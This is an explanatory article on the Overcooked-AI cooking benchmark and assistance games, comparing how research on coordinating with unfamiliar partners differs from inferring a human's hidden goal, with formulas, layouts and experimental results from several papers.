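# Coordination and goal inference in Overcooked-AI and its hidden-goal variants

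## The cooking game and the assistance game

Overcooked-AI is a simplified version of the cooperative video game Overcooked. Two players, each a person or an AI agent, share a small kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can before time runs out. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the environment, which has become one of the most common for studying whether an AI agent can work with an unfamiliar partner. Both players earn the same points, and the rules for earning them never change.

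An assistance game is a mathematical model of one agent helping another. Like the cooking game, it has two players who share a reward, but at the start only the human knows what the reward is for. The AI player, or helper, has to work this out from the human's behaviour while helping. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the model, under the name in its title, to formalise the problem of getting machines to pursue what people actually want.

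In the cooking game, an agent can coordinate well with an unfamiliar partner without having to infer what that partner wants. The game is still easy to confuse with the assistance game because research on both often uses cooking as an example. Later versions add several recipes, private preferences, or orders that only one player sees, and it takes some care to tell which of these test assistance.

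### Overcooked-AI as released

The kitchen is a grid of tiles, each of which is floor, a counter, a pot, a serving area, or a dispenser with an unlimited supply of onions or dishes. At each timestep, a player moves up, down, left or right, stays still, or chooses "interact". The effect of "interact" depends on the tile the player is facing. For example, a player facing an onion dispenser picks up an onion, and a player who is holding an onion and facing a counter puts it down.

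To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot, leave them to cook for 20 timesteps, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. For each soup, the players must use "interact" at least nine times (six for the onions and three for the dish, the soup and the delivery) and walk between stations, and they may split these steps however the layout allows. Carroll and colleagues measured a pair by its total reward over 400 timesteps. Since a pot finishes at most one soup every 20 timesteps, a pair with a single pot scores below 400 points.

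The smallest kitchen, Cramped Room, looks like this in CoGrid's *Grid & Layouts*, part of the documentation for a later reimplementation. C marks a counter, U the pot, O an onion dispenser, = the plates and @ the delivery zone:

```
CCUCC
O   O
C   C
C=C@C
```

Two cooks share six floor tiles here, so the difficulty lies in not walking into each other. The other four layouts shift the difficulty elsewhere. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player has a better position for some jobs than for others; one is well placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver, and the pair does best if each sticks to what their side makes easy. Coordination Ring is a loop of floor around a central counter, with the onions at the bottom left and the pots at the top right:

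```
CCCUC
C   U
= C C
O   C
CO@CC
```

Players who circle the loop in opposite directions meet head-on, so they need to settle on a direction or give way. Forced Coordination removes collisions, but neither player can serve a dish alone, so every soup requires a joint plan. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter to the pot is more efficient than carrying them all the way round, but players may not notice this at once.

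Both players can see the whole kitchen. The agents that Carroll and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward) received a complete encoding of the grid, including the players' positions and the objects on the counters. To speed up learning, the researchers also gave these agents small extra rewards for intermediate steps such as putting an onion in a pot, and phased these rewards out during training. A designer can do this only when the value of each step is clear in advance. In the 2019 work, the reward is a function R(s) of the state of the kitchen, and neither player has any further quantity to discover. This lets researchers study coordination separately from the learning of preferences.

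The rules differ between versions, so raw scores are hard to compare across papers. The current software package, HumanCompatibleAI's *Overcooked-AI*, allows soups with up to three ingredients. The reimplementation in CoGrid's *Overcooked* has seven actions, tomatoes as well as onions, and a cooking time of 30 steps. "Overcooked-AI" without qualification means the 2019 rules.

### Learning to play, and playing with strangers

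Overcooked-AI is a common-payoff game, meaning every player receives the same reward, so nobody gains from a partner's mistake. Such games are hard for two strangers because they often have several equally good solutions. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, give the example of two agents who meet face to face and need to pass. They can pass if both move to their own left or both move to their own right, but a player who has only practised one of these solutions may block a partner who favours the other. Such a solution, which works only if both players follow it, is called a convention.

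Conventions are why the choice of training partner matters so much. In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. It can settle on any convention, because its partner will always have settled on the same one. In cross-play, researchers pair agents from separate training runs to check whether they can still work together. Zero-shot coordination is the ability to play well with a partner never met in training, without any practice games.

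People are the partners of most interest, but training with them is slow and expensive, so researchers can use behaviour cloning to build a substitute. A model learns to copy recorded human play by predicting the action a person took in each situation. Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 recordings of human pairs per layout, divided them in two, and trained one model on each part. They used the first model as a practice partner for an agent and kept the second for testing. These models imitate how a person plays, but in the 2019 kitchen they have no hidden goal for the agent to infer, because the recorded players were all making the same onion soup.

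### The assistance game

Research on assistance also uses kitchens. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) studies the same basic problem under the name "hidden-goal Markov decision process" and includes a kitchen in which the user has one of eight recipes in mind and the assistant does not know which. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a smaller example that is enough to explain the formal definition. A human and a robot are preparing a meal. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or a tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), but cannot simply name the meal. This assumption is meant to mimic the trouble people have in spelling out what they want.

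The components of the game are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the meal example |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world, visible to both players | How many units of each ingredient are ready |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | Actions available to the human and to the helper | Prepare one unit of bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing |
| T | Probability of the next state, given the current state and both actions | The new units join those already prepared |
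| Θ | Set of possible reward parameters θ | Sandwich or tomato soup |
| P₀ | Prior distribution over starting states and θ, known to both | An empty table and, say, even odds for the two meals |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | Reward, the same for both players | 1 for completing the meal the human wants, otherwise 0 |
| γ | Discount factor, between 0 and 1 | Below 1, an early meal is worth more than a late one |

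Each game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn at random from the prior. The human sees θ, but the helper does not. At every timestep both players see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. The value of θ stays fixed until the game ends.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the version that Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, use for a house-building game in Minecraft, the human's policy πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) gives the probability of each human action in state s when the human wants θ. The helper's policy πᴿ(aᴿ | h) depends only on the history h, meaning the states and actions so far. The two policies together have an expected return of

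J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

where the average runs over everything uncertain, including θ. A helper with a high return does well across the range of things the human might want. One that always makes sandwiches fails whenever the human wants soup, however skilfully it makes them.

The history contains no past rewards. This matters in a kitchen because if the score were visible and rose only after the right soup, the first successful delivery would reveal θ.

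The helper needs the whole history because, as Fern and colleagues point out, any earlier action may be evidence about the goal. Suppose one slice of bread is ready. The helper has reason to expect a sandwich if the human prepared the slice, but learns nothing about the human's wishes if it prepared the slice itself. The table is in the same state either way, so the helper needs a record of who did what to tell the two cases apart.

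### Why a fixed human makes the problem simpler

If the human follows a fixed policy that depends on the state and θ but not on what the helper may be thinking, the helper can treat the human as part of the environment. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that finding the helper's best response, the policy with the highest return against that human, is then equivalent to solving a single-agent partially observable Markov decision process. This is a standard model of an agent that makes a series of decisions without seeing the full state of the world. Here the full state is (s, θ), and θ is hidden.

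The step is short. From the helper's point of view, the chance that the human takes action aᴴ and the world moves to state s′ is

P(s′, aᴴ | s, θ, aᴿ) = T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ).

The physics of the kitchen, T, are the same whatever the human wants, so all the evidence about θ comes through πᴴ. A helper that holds a belief b(θ) can therefore update it after each human action by Bayes' rule:

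b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ).

If a human picks at random among the ingredient units the desired meal requires, they start with bread two-thirds of the time when they want a sandwich and a quarter of the time when they want soup. A helper that initially considers the two meals equally likely should raise the probability of a sandwich from 1/2 to 8/11, or about 73 per cent, after seeing the human start with bread. Starting with tomatoes would show that the human wants soup. Starting with meat is much weaker evidence for a sandwich than starting with bread, and raises its probability only to 4/7.

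The helper can also be useful before it is sure which meal the human wants. Malik and colleagues describe a plan in which the robot prepares meat first, since both meals need it, then adds bread or tomatoes, whichever the human has responded with. The helper has to infer the goal and choose its actions together here, and a good helper chooses actions that will still be useful if its current guess is wrong.

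This calculation does not require a perfectly rational human, and Fern and colleagues allow the user's policy to be arbitrarily poor. But the helper does need a model of that policy, because it cannot interpret an action without some idea of how people with different goals behave. If the model is bad, the helper makes confident errors about θ.

### When the human teaches

A real person may act differently after noticing that the helper is watching. Someone who wants soup has a reason to start with tomatoes, because starting with bread would leave the goal unclear to the helper. This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the human as a full player. With a shared reward, both players benefit if the human teaches and the helper learns, so the game doesn't have to specify either aim. The human's behaviour then depends on how the helper will interpret it, and the argument that assumes a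 fixed human policy no longer applies directly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the joint problem still reduces to a single-agent one. They imagine a coordinator who cannot see θ and issues instructions to both players. The human's instruction is a rule covering every possible θ, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". The hidden state has only |S| · |Θ| possible values, but the number of possible instructions is |Aᴴ| raised to the power |Θ|, times |Aᴿ|. With four actions per player, that is 64 instructions for two meals and 262,144 for eight. Malik and colleagues removed the exponential dependence on |Θ|. Because the human knows θ and everything the helper knows, their method can directly compute the human's best reply to any plan the helper might follow, and it searches over only the helper's four actions.

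The rule about bread and tomatoes is itself a convention, and a helper that doesn't know it may interpret the same opening moves differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that their optimal pair of policies is the best the human and helper could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ, and that a working system would also have to cope with partners who have made no such agreement. Assistance games therefore contain the coordination problem of Overcooked-AI and add the problem of inferring the human's goal. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues have since analysed a repeated version in which the human observes a hidden state and the assistant sees only the human's actions.

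### What the AI player does not know

An assistance game becomes something like Overcooked-AI when Θ has only one entry. If onion soup is the only possible goal, the helper is certain of θ from the first step, and no observation can change its belief. Fern and colleagues note that if the assistant knows both the goal and the user's policy, its task becomes an ordinary decision problem with nothing hidden.

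That proviso is what makes Overcooked-AI difficult. The agent knows the reward but does not know πᴴ, so it does not know which way round the ring the partner will walk or whether the partner will fetch the next plate. Carroll and colleagues describe a moment in Asymmetric Advantages when a human stands near the dishes and a finished soup. An observer can guess that the human is about to pick up a plate, even though the pair would do better if the human went for an onion. Guessing a partner's next step within a known task is subtask inference, and changing one's own plans in response is partner adaptation. Neither changes what a delivered soup is worth. Goal inference, by contrast, occurs in the meal example, where the helper learns which meal will earn the reward when the human reaches for tomatoes.

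In the cooking game, the AI player has to discover how its partner works, and in the assistance game it also has to discover what its partner wants. The two can look alike from the outside, since in both the AI player watches a human and then does something useful. A kitchen with a second soup on the menu could resemble either game, because the order may be displayed to both players or known to only one of them.

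## The view that Overcooked-AI isolates coordination by design

Rohin Shah, the second author of the paper that introduced Overcooked-AI, defended its lack of a hidden goal soon after the release. Shah argued that full assistance games are extremely hard to solve. Deep reinforcement learning has trouble learning what a person wants while also learning to work with that person, so anyone who scales up the whole game ends up with an environment that involves little strategy. Shah therefore suggested working on the parts separately. Research on assistance games had mostly dealt with preference learning, usually with a single agent. Researchers could also study coordination on its own by assuming that the agent knows the true reward, as Overcooked-AI does.

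Shah presented this as a rationalisation after the fact, and the paper has a different motivation. By 2019, agents trained by self-play had performed impressively against human experts in games such as Go and Dota. Carroll and colleagues expected the method to break down when the human was a partner rather than an opponent, and used two small examples to explain why. In the competitive example, the agent chooses a move that should earn 3 points against a perfect opponent, but the human makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative example, the agent chooses a move that leads to 8 points with a perfect partner, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1. A known reward suits an experiment on this problem because, when an agent scores badly with a human, the researchers can rule out that it was cooking the wrong dish.

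### What remains uncertain

Let φ stand for the partner's way of playing, such as which direction they take round Coordination Ring. An agent that knows neither θ nor φ needs a joint belief about them, which it updates after each human action by the rule

b′(θ, φ) ∝ b(θ, φ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ, φ).

When onion soup, θ₀, is the only possible goal, the belief in every other θ starts at zero and stays there, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. The rule reduces to

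b′(φ) ∝ b(φ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ₀, φ),

and the only thing left to learn is the partner's policy. For example, an agent might start with even odds on a clockwise and an anticlockwise partner. If each type steps in its preferred direction nine times out of ten, one clockwise step raises the probability of a clockwise partner to 90 per cent, and a second raises it to about 99 per cent.

This knowledge helps the agent predict what will happen next, but the reward function does not depend on φ, so a soup is worth 20 points whichever way the partner walks. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ, so the helper can learn from new evidence about θ that the dish it has been making is worthless.

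Even without uncertainty about θ, the agent needs a reasonable prior over partners. For example, suppose two players each say "heads" or "tails" at the same moment and win only if they match. An agent that considers every possible partner equally likely can do no better than chance, while one that knows people tend to say "heads" can do much better. In Overcooked-AI, recordings of human play or a varied population of training partners can supply such a prior.

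### Guessing the next step and guessing the goal

In the example from Asymmetric Advantages, the human appears to be going for a plate when an onion would be better, and the agent is facing a pot that isn't full. The best plan is for the human to fill the pot and the agent to deliver the soup, because the layout makes each better placed for that task. Carroll and colleagues explain that an agent that assumes a perfect partner will expect the human to turn round for an onion, so it will keep heading for its own dish dispenser. Both players then go for a plate, and neither brings the onion.

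To avoid this, the agent has to work out which job the human is doing and take the other one. If the human alone knew whether to make onion or tomato soup, seeing them go for a plate would still help the agent choose its next job, but would not tell it which ingredient to put in the pot.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, developed Bayesian Delegation, a method for inferring subtasks. Their kitchens are also modelled on Overcooked, but the players chop ingredients and combine them on a plate, and the aim is to finish one recipe as quickly as possible. All the agents share the reward and work from the same list of subtasks. For a salad, these include chopping the tomato, chopping the lettuce and putting both on a plate. An agent cannot see which subtask each of the others has chosen.

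Each agent keeps a probability for every possible allocation of agents to subtasks, written ta. With two agents and two subtasks there are four, since the agents may split the work in either of two ways or both join in on either subtask. After observing a history H of states and actions, the agent computes

P(ta | H) ∝ P(ta) · ∏ₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, ta).

An action is more likely under an allocation if it brings the player closer to finishing their assigned subtask. The likelihood is proportional to exp(β · Q*), multiplied across the agents, where Q* measures how good the action is for that subtask and β how reliably the agent expects others to choose good actions. At β = 0, the agent assumes others act at random. The prior rules out subtasks that nobody can start yet and favours those that will take less time. The agent then picks the most probable allocation and plans its own part in it.

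Pairs using this method needed 35.3 timesteps on average, compared with 71.1 for pairs of "greedy" agents, which each took whichever subtask they could finish fastest and ignored their partner's actions. Most of this improvement did not depend on watching the partner, because a version that never updated its prior from others' behaviour took 37.6. Updating made more difference in teams of three, where it cut the time from 41.3 to 34.5. These figures come from teams of identical agents, but Wang and colleagues also found that their method did better than the alternatives when paired with agents of other types.

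The "hidden intentions" inferred in the paper are steps such as "chop the lettuce", within a recipe that every agent already has. The underlying technique, inverse planning, can also be used to infer goals.

### How a trained policy "knows" the reward

In the 2019 study, the learning algorithm used the reward during training to make the neural-network agents' high-scoring actions more likely. The finished policy converts the current state of the kitchen into probabilities for six actions, and it need not contain any representation of the reward. Since the encoding of the kitchen does not specify what a soup is worth, the policy would go on making onion soup even if deliveries stopped earning points.

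Shah's assumption that the agent knows the reward is best read as meaning that the designers trained the policy to maximise the same reward they later used to test it. Such a policy needs only one way of behaving in each situation, whereas an assistance policy must be able to act differently in the same kitchen depending on what it has learned about θ.

The 2019 networks also had no memory, so they could react to where the partner was standing and facing but could not accumulate information about the partner over many timesteps. Carroll and colleagues describe their agents as static at test time and suggest online adaptation as future work.

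### The 2019 experiment

The main comparison was between agents trained only with other AI agents and an agent trained with a model of a human. Some of the first group learned by self-play and others by population-based training, in which agents train in pairs and the algorithm regularly replaces the worst performers with modified copies of the best. The human-aware agent began in self-play and gradually switched to training with a human model built by behaviour cloning.

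The clones learned from recorded games played by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Carroll and colleagues discarded incomplete and very poor games, and each remaining game lasted about 1,200 timesteps. The clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers made them move at random after three timesteps in the same place. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clones scored well below the average person.

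In simulation, the team paired each agent with the second clone, kept for testing. The agents from self-play and population-based training did extremely well with themselves, but with the clone they struggled even to match an agent that imitated people. The human-aware agent did better than both, but it fell short of an agent trained with the test clone itself, which suggests that a more accurate human model would have helped further.

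On the two layouts where planning was feasible, a planner that assumed an optimal partner did badly with the clone, and giving it an exact model of the clone improved its score. But a planner that used the first clone to predict the second got stuck in loops and could do much worse. It had the right goal throughout, so its errors came entirely from a poor model of its partner.

Sixty people then played all five layouts, each person with only one type of agent. Agent type significantly affected reward (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the human-aware agent scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). It led in three layouts and roughly tied with the better of the other two agents in the rest. The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learned to work around an agent's habits,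 which the clones could not do.

Carroll and colleagues concluded from watching the games that the gains came from adapting to the human. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there while the human filled the bottom one. The human-aware agent used both pots. In Coordination Ring, agents trained without human data usually stuck to one direction for each part of the job and repeatedly collided with the human until the human gave way. The human-aware agent tended to follow the human's route when carrying onions, but took the shortest path when taking a plate to collect a soup. Carroll and colleagues call these observations speculative and say that practising with an erratic clone may simply have exposed the agent to more states.

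### Partner adaptation in 2026

Researchers still use the game mainly to test how well an agent works with unfamiliar partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked and say almost all focus on covering the range of possible partners.

Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) are typical in choosing Overcooked-AI because its coordination challenges "arise solely from partner behavior". Their paper, *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, tests partner-aware skill discovery (PASD) in the five original layouts. A PASD agent has a manager that chooses one of a handful of skills and a controller that chooses individual moves to carry it out. During training, the agent earns a bonus when the same skill leads to similar situations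 with different partners and different skills lead to distinguishable ones. The bonus is meant to make each skill a consistent response to a partner's way of playing, such as circling the ring clockwise.

In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), the same three researchers use a different bonus. Their method, intrinsic action disentanglement (IAD), rewards the controller when its choice of action depends strongly on the current skill. The bonus is

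KL( π(a | s, z) ‖ π(a | s) ),

which measures how far the action probabilities under skill z differ from the average over all skills. It is zero if every skill produces the same behaviour.

Both agents trained with 16 self-play partners of varying style and ability. Unlike Hidden-Utility Self-Play, an earlier approach, neither method uses a partner with a hidden reward. The next table gives the agents' mean scores with unfamiliar AI partners and with people, rounded to whole points. Both papers used HiPT, an older two-level method, as a comparison.

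| Layout | HiPT with AI | PASD with AI | IAD with AI | HiPT with people | PASD with people | IAD with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 118 | 166 | 173 | 80 | 118 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 86 | 146 | 141 | 136 | 198 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 101 | 115 | 46 | 60 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 38 | 57 | 60 | 40 | 63 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 36 | 47 | 44 | 20 | 35 | 35 |

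The new methods beat HiPT everywhere, but the results with people need caution. The two papers describe different agents and numbers of valid participants (19 for PASD and 24 for IAD), yet their scores with people match to the nearest point in every layout. The results should not count as independent confirmations until someone explains the match. Both papers also report improvements of 22 to 47 per cent with people, but the means in the table imply 30 to 75 per cent.

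PASD also shows that the training reward can differ from the test score. In every layout except Forced Coordination, Ahmad and colleagues gave the agent 3 points for picking up an onion or putting one in a pot, and deducted 20 when its partner delivered a soup. If this penalty is added to the normal 20 points for a delivery, the partner's deliveries were worth nothing to the agent in training, although they still counted in full toward the pair's test score.

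Other methods make the inference about the partner more explicit. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduced an agent that sorts recorded behaviour into a set of typical strategies and works out which one its current partner is using. At each timestep, it multiplies the weight of each strategy z by p(a | z)^η, where p(a | z) is the probability of the partner's action a under that strategy. At η = 1, this is Bayes' rule. The agent then spreads a little weight evenly across all strategies, in case the partner changes approach. A helper could use the same calculation to infer θ, but here z describes how the partner plays. In a modified kitchen with two recipes and a shared team score, the agent outscored two alternatives in a study with 119 participants (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003).

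Zhang and colleagues instead trained their agent to predict the next state of the kitchen. Since that state depends partly on the partner's move, predicting it accurately requires some information about the partner. They found that the agent's internal state carried information about the partner's skill, and that its behaviour varied accordingly. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent usually put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled. With a weaker partner, it tended to use the other pot, which needed only one more onion to start a soup. The agent had the highest average score with 73 human participants, who also rated it the most adaptable. It was trained on many kitchen layouts, but the reward function was the same in all of them.

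Most of these studies measure coordination by total score, but one good player can sometimes earn many points alone. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) avoids this problem by using only layouts where a high score requires collaboration. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also counts collisions between the human and the agent per delivery. Both approaches measure teamwork better, but neither tests whether an agent can discover what its partner wants.

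### Do the two halves add up to assistance?

Shah's claim that assistance requires coordination is hard to dispute. A helper that knows someone wants soup can still block their way to the pot. It is less clear whether good coordination and good preference learning would together be enough for assistance. Suppose one team has built an excellent partner for every known goal, and another has built a system that infers goals as well as the available evidence allows. The obvious way to combine them is to find the most probable goal and hand control to the partner trained for it.

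This can fail in the meal example from Malik and colleagues. After the human starts with bread, the probability of a sandwich is about 73 per cent. The sandwich still needs one unit of bread and one of meat, and a partner trained for sandwiches has no reason to prefer either, as long as the human prepares the other. Meat is the safer choice because, unlike bread, it would also be useful for soup.

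A better combination would choose the action with the highest average value across both trained partners, weighted by the probability of each goal, which would favour the meat. But each partner calculates the value of an action as if the goal were already known, so neither assigns any value to finding out more. A helper built this way would never pause to see which ingredient the human picks up next, even when a short delay would prevent a serious mistake. Getting that behaviour requires training or planning for the combined problem.

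Splitting the problem also changes what the human does. *The assistive multi-armed bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who is learning which of several options gives the most reward, helped by a robot that sees the person's choices but not the rewards. The paper shows that a person who does better alone will not necessarily do better with the robot, because another way of choosing may tell the robot more about the rewards. Unlike the human in a standard assistance game, this person does not know the rewards at the start, but the result is still a reason not to judge human behaviour by how well it works without a helper.

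*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* raises a related problem with timing. Researchers often collect demonstrations before training begins, when the human is least sure what information the agent will need. People explaining a task to each other keep communicating throughout and respond to what the other person does. According to *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), neural networks trained to solve an assistance game have learned ways to share information, seek it and answer questions. In Overcooked-AI, an agent would have no reason to ask its partner which soup they want.

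As the rule of starting with bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup showed, inferring a goal can be a coordination problem in its own right. In the model that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use, the human chooses an action based on their preference, and the assistant chooses a reply based on that action. The reward is

r(π_H(θ), π_A(π_H(θ)); θ),

so the value of the human's action depends on how the assistant interprets it. An agent cannot practise interpreting such signals in a kitchen with one known goal. It cannot learn to do so from recordings of people working alone either, since those people had no assistant to signal to.

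Studying coordination separately can still make sense, especially given the difficulty Shah described. Laidlaw and colleagues note that earlier work on assistance games used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible goals. Their Minecraft assistant has to coordinate and infer the goal from a far larger set within the same game.

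## The view that Overcooked-AI mostly tests familiarity with unusual states

Shah's defence of Overcooked-AI assumes that agents fail with strangers because they coordinate badly. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that most of these failures happen because the agents are in unfamiliar situations. An agent trained by self-play sees only the situations that it and its copies create. A new partner who takes a different route or leaves a plate in an odd place can put the agent in a situation it has never practised, where its actions may be useless. If they are right, the agent mainly needs more varied practice, and the original kitchens are a poor benchmark for zero-shot coordination.

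When a human left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, some of the agents that Carroll and colleagues put online stood in a corner, and others kept picking up and putting down the same onion. The agents could still have made soup using steps they already knew.

Gessler and colleagues list three possible causes of the gap between an agent's self-play and cross-play scores. Training may have produced a poor strategy, a good strategy may fail in unfamiliar states, or two agents may follow incompatible conventions. The researchers count only the third as a true coordination problem.

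### When both players see the whole kitchen

Because nothing in the kitchen is hidden, each player can work out the best joint plans from the current state, pick one and carry out their half. Neither has to remember earlier events or communicate. If a player guesses wrong about the other's plan, the next state shows where the other went, and both can plan again. Gessler and colleagues conclude that two such players fail only if they choose plans that clash immediately.

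When two players meet head-on in Coordination Ring, one has to back up. If each gives way at random half the time, exactly one of them will do so on 50 per cent of attempts, so they need two attempts on average. Two agents that never give way stay stuck until the game ends. Neither pair has a convention for who backs up, but the pair that gives way at random loses only a few timesteps.

Agents can still need conventions when the whole state is visible. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* includes a game in which four agents start on the same tile of a fully visible grid and earn the most when each reaches a different goal. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals. Ordinary self-play teams scored 990, but teams that mixed agents from separate training runs averaged 77. The argument about Overcooked-AI therefore also depends on Gessler and colleagues' claim that most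 of its layouts have straightforward solutions with few alternative conventions.

*Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this view some independent support. It notes that two cooks may both contribute to a dish without having to coordinate tightly, and suggests that this is why methods that barely enforce coordination did relatively well in the game.

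### The button game

Gessler and colleagues use a guessing game to show how separately trained agents can fail when paired, even when they need no convention. Alice sees a pet cat or dog and presses one of N buttons. Bob cannot see the pet, but he sees which of 2N light bulbs comes on and then guesses which pet it is. Both players get 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

If Alice presses button a, the bulb that lights up is number

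2a + p,

where p is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. Button 3 lights bulb 6 for a cat and bulb 7 for a dog, while button 5 lights bulb 10 or 11. An even number always means a cat and an odd number a dog, so Bob can guess correctly whichever button Alice prefers.

The researchers trained ten pairs of agents by self-play. The agents in each pair succeeded together but often failed with partners from other pairs. If Alice always presses button 3, her Bob practises with only bulbs 6 and 7 and learns nothing about bulb 10. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner. Bob therefore needed only to practise with all the bulbs, although the ten pairs seem to have incompatible conventions when judged by their scores alone.

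### Practising from other agents' situations

To test whether the same thing happens in Overcooked-AI, Gessler and colleagues trained two groups of ten agents on each original layout. One group used ordinary self-play. For the other, the researchers paired the agents with one another, ran some games and saved every tenth state. Each agent then trained in self-play, starting every episode from a randomly chosen saved state. The researchers repeated this process ten times during training and kept the total amount of practice the same for both groups.

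This method, called state augmentation, let agents practise in situations that arise with other partners, but no agent trained with another. The table gives average scores over 500 games per pairing.

| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Augmented: self-play | Augmented: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
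| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

The first two layouts had almost no gap. In Forced Coordination, different starting states nearly removed the gap. Some pairs of ordinary agents failed completely in the last three layouts, but no augmented pair did. Cross-play scores more than doubled in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, which is strong evidence that unfamiliar states cause much of the trouble AI agents have coordinating with each other.

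But the remaining gaps amount to more than three soups a game in Coordination Ring and about two in Counter Circuit. Clashing conventions and differences in skill may each explain part of the gaps. In Coordination Ring, some augmented agents found a more efficient strategy that scored about 300 in self-play, while others stayed close to the old level.

### How far the experiment reaches

The augmented agents were tested with the same agents whose games had supplied their starting states, so they had already practised in situations their test partners helped create. Training from a shared pool of states could also have led all ten to the same habits. For example, if most saved states in Coordination Ring showed the cooks moving clockwise, every agent would have had some reason to continue that way. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) warn in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot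 Multi-agent Coordination* that agents trained by one method can score well in cross-play simply because they all settled on the same strategy. The researchers therefore also paired agents trained by different methods.

The experiment doesn't fully separate coping with unusual states from adapting to partners either. Like the 2019 networks, these networks had no memory, so a partner could influence them only through the current state of the kitchen. An agent that learns what to do when someone is blocking its path has learned both to handle a new state and something about working with others.

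The gap varies between studies. In Cramped Room, Gessler and colleagues measured a gap of 2 points for ordinary self-play, but *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports 66 for the same layout and a similar training method. A method with a small gap can also score low. In Counter Circuit, that paper's method had a gap of 78 and a cross-play score of 168, while another method with a gap of 4 scored 107 in cross-play.

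The ten agents in each group differed only in the random numbers used in training, so a person may play in ways that none of them would. Cramped Room had almost no cross-play gap, yet a human had brought the older agents to a halt there by misplacing a few plates. This supports the view that unfamiliar states are a problem, but it is also a reason not to treat good cross-play as proof that an agent can work with people.

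### The answer from 2019

Carroll and colleagues had considered the same explanation for the success of their human-aware agent, which was trained with an erratic model that imitated human play. They thought it unlikely for two reasons.

Population-based training should make agents more robust than self-play does, yet agents trained this way had the same trouble with the clone. This is fairly weak evidence, because the algorithm keeps copying its best performers and the population may end up with similar habits.

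The other reason, the planner's poor performance with the clone, is harder to dismiss. At every timestep, the planner computed a near-optimal plan for both cooks, took the first step, observed its partner's action and planned again. This is very close to the procedure in Gessler and colleagues' argument about full visibility, and a planner can plan from a state it has never encountered. It still did badly, apparently in large part because its plans assumed optimal movement from a much slower partner.

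Seeing the whole kitchen is enough for coordination only if both players plan in compatible ways. A planner that assumes a person will do this can keep making the same mistake. The evidence is limited to two layouts and a simulated human, but it shows that a poor model of the partner can hurt coordination even when every state is familiar.

Carroll and colleagues conceded that reinforcement learning on a wide enough range of states might recover most of the lost performance. They proposed training a single agent to work in any kitchen. Such an agent might have to learn more general ways of cooperating, perhaps the same ones people use, and self-play might then be good enough.

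### Do varied kitchens solve the problem?

Jha and colleagues ran something close to that experiment. Their method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), trains an agent by self-play in a huge variety of generated kitchens. The generator reuses the wall structures of the five original layouts but moves the pots, ingredients and other objects. The researchers kept the exact originals out of training, but CEC agents had higher average cross-play scores on them than agents trained on each one by other methods. On 100 other generated kitchens, the agents trained on a single layout scored zero.

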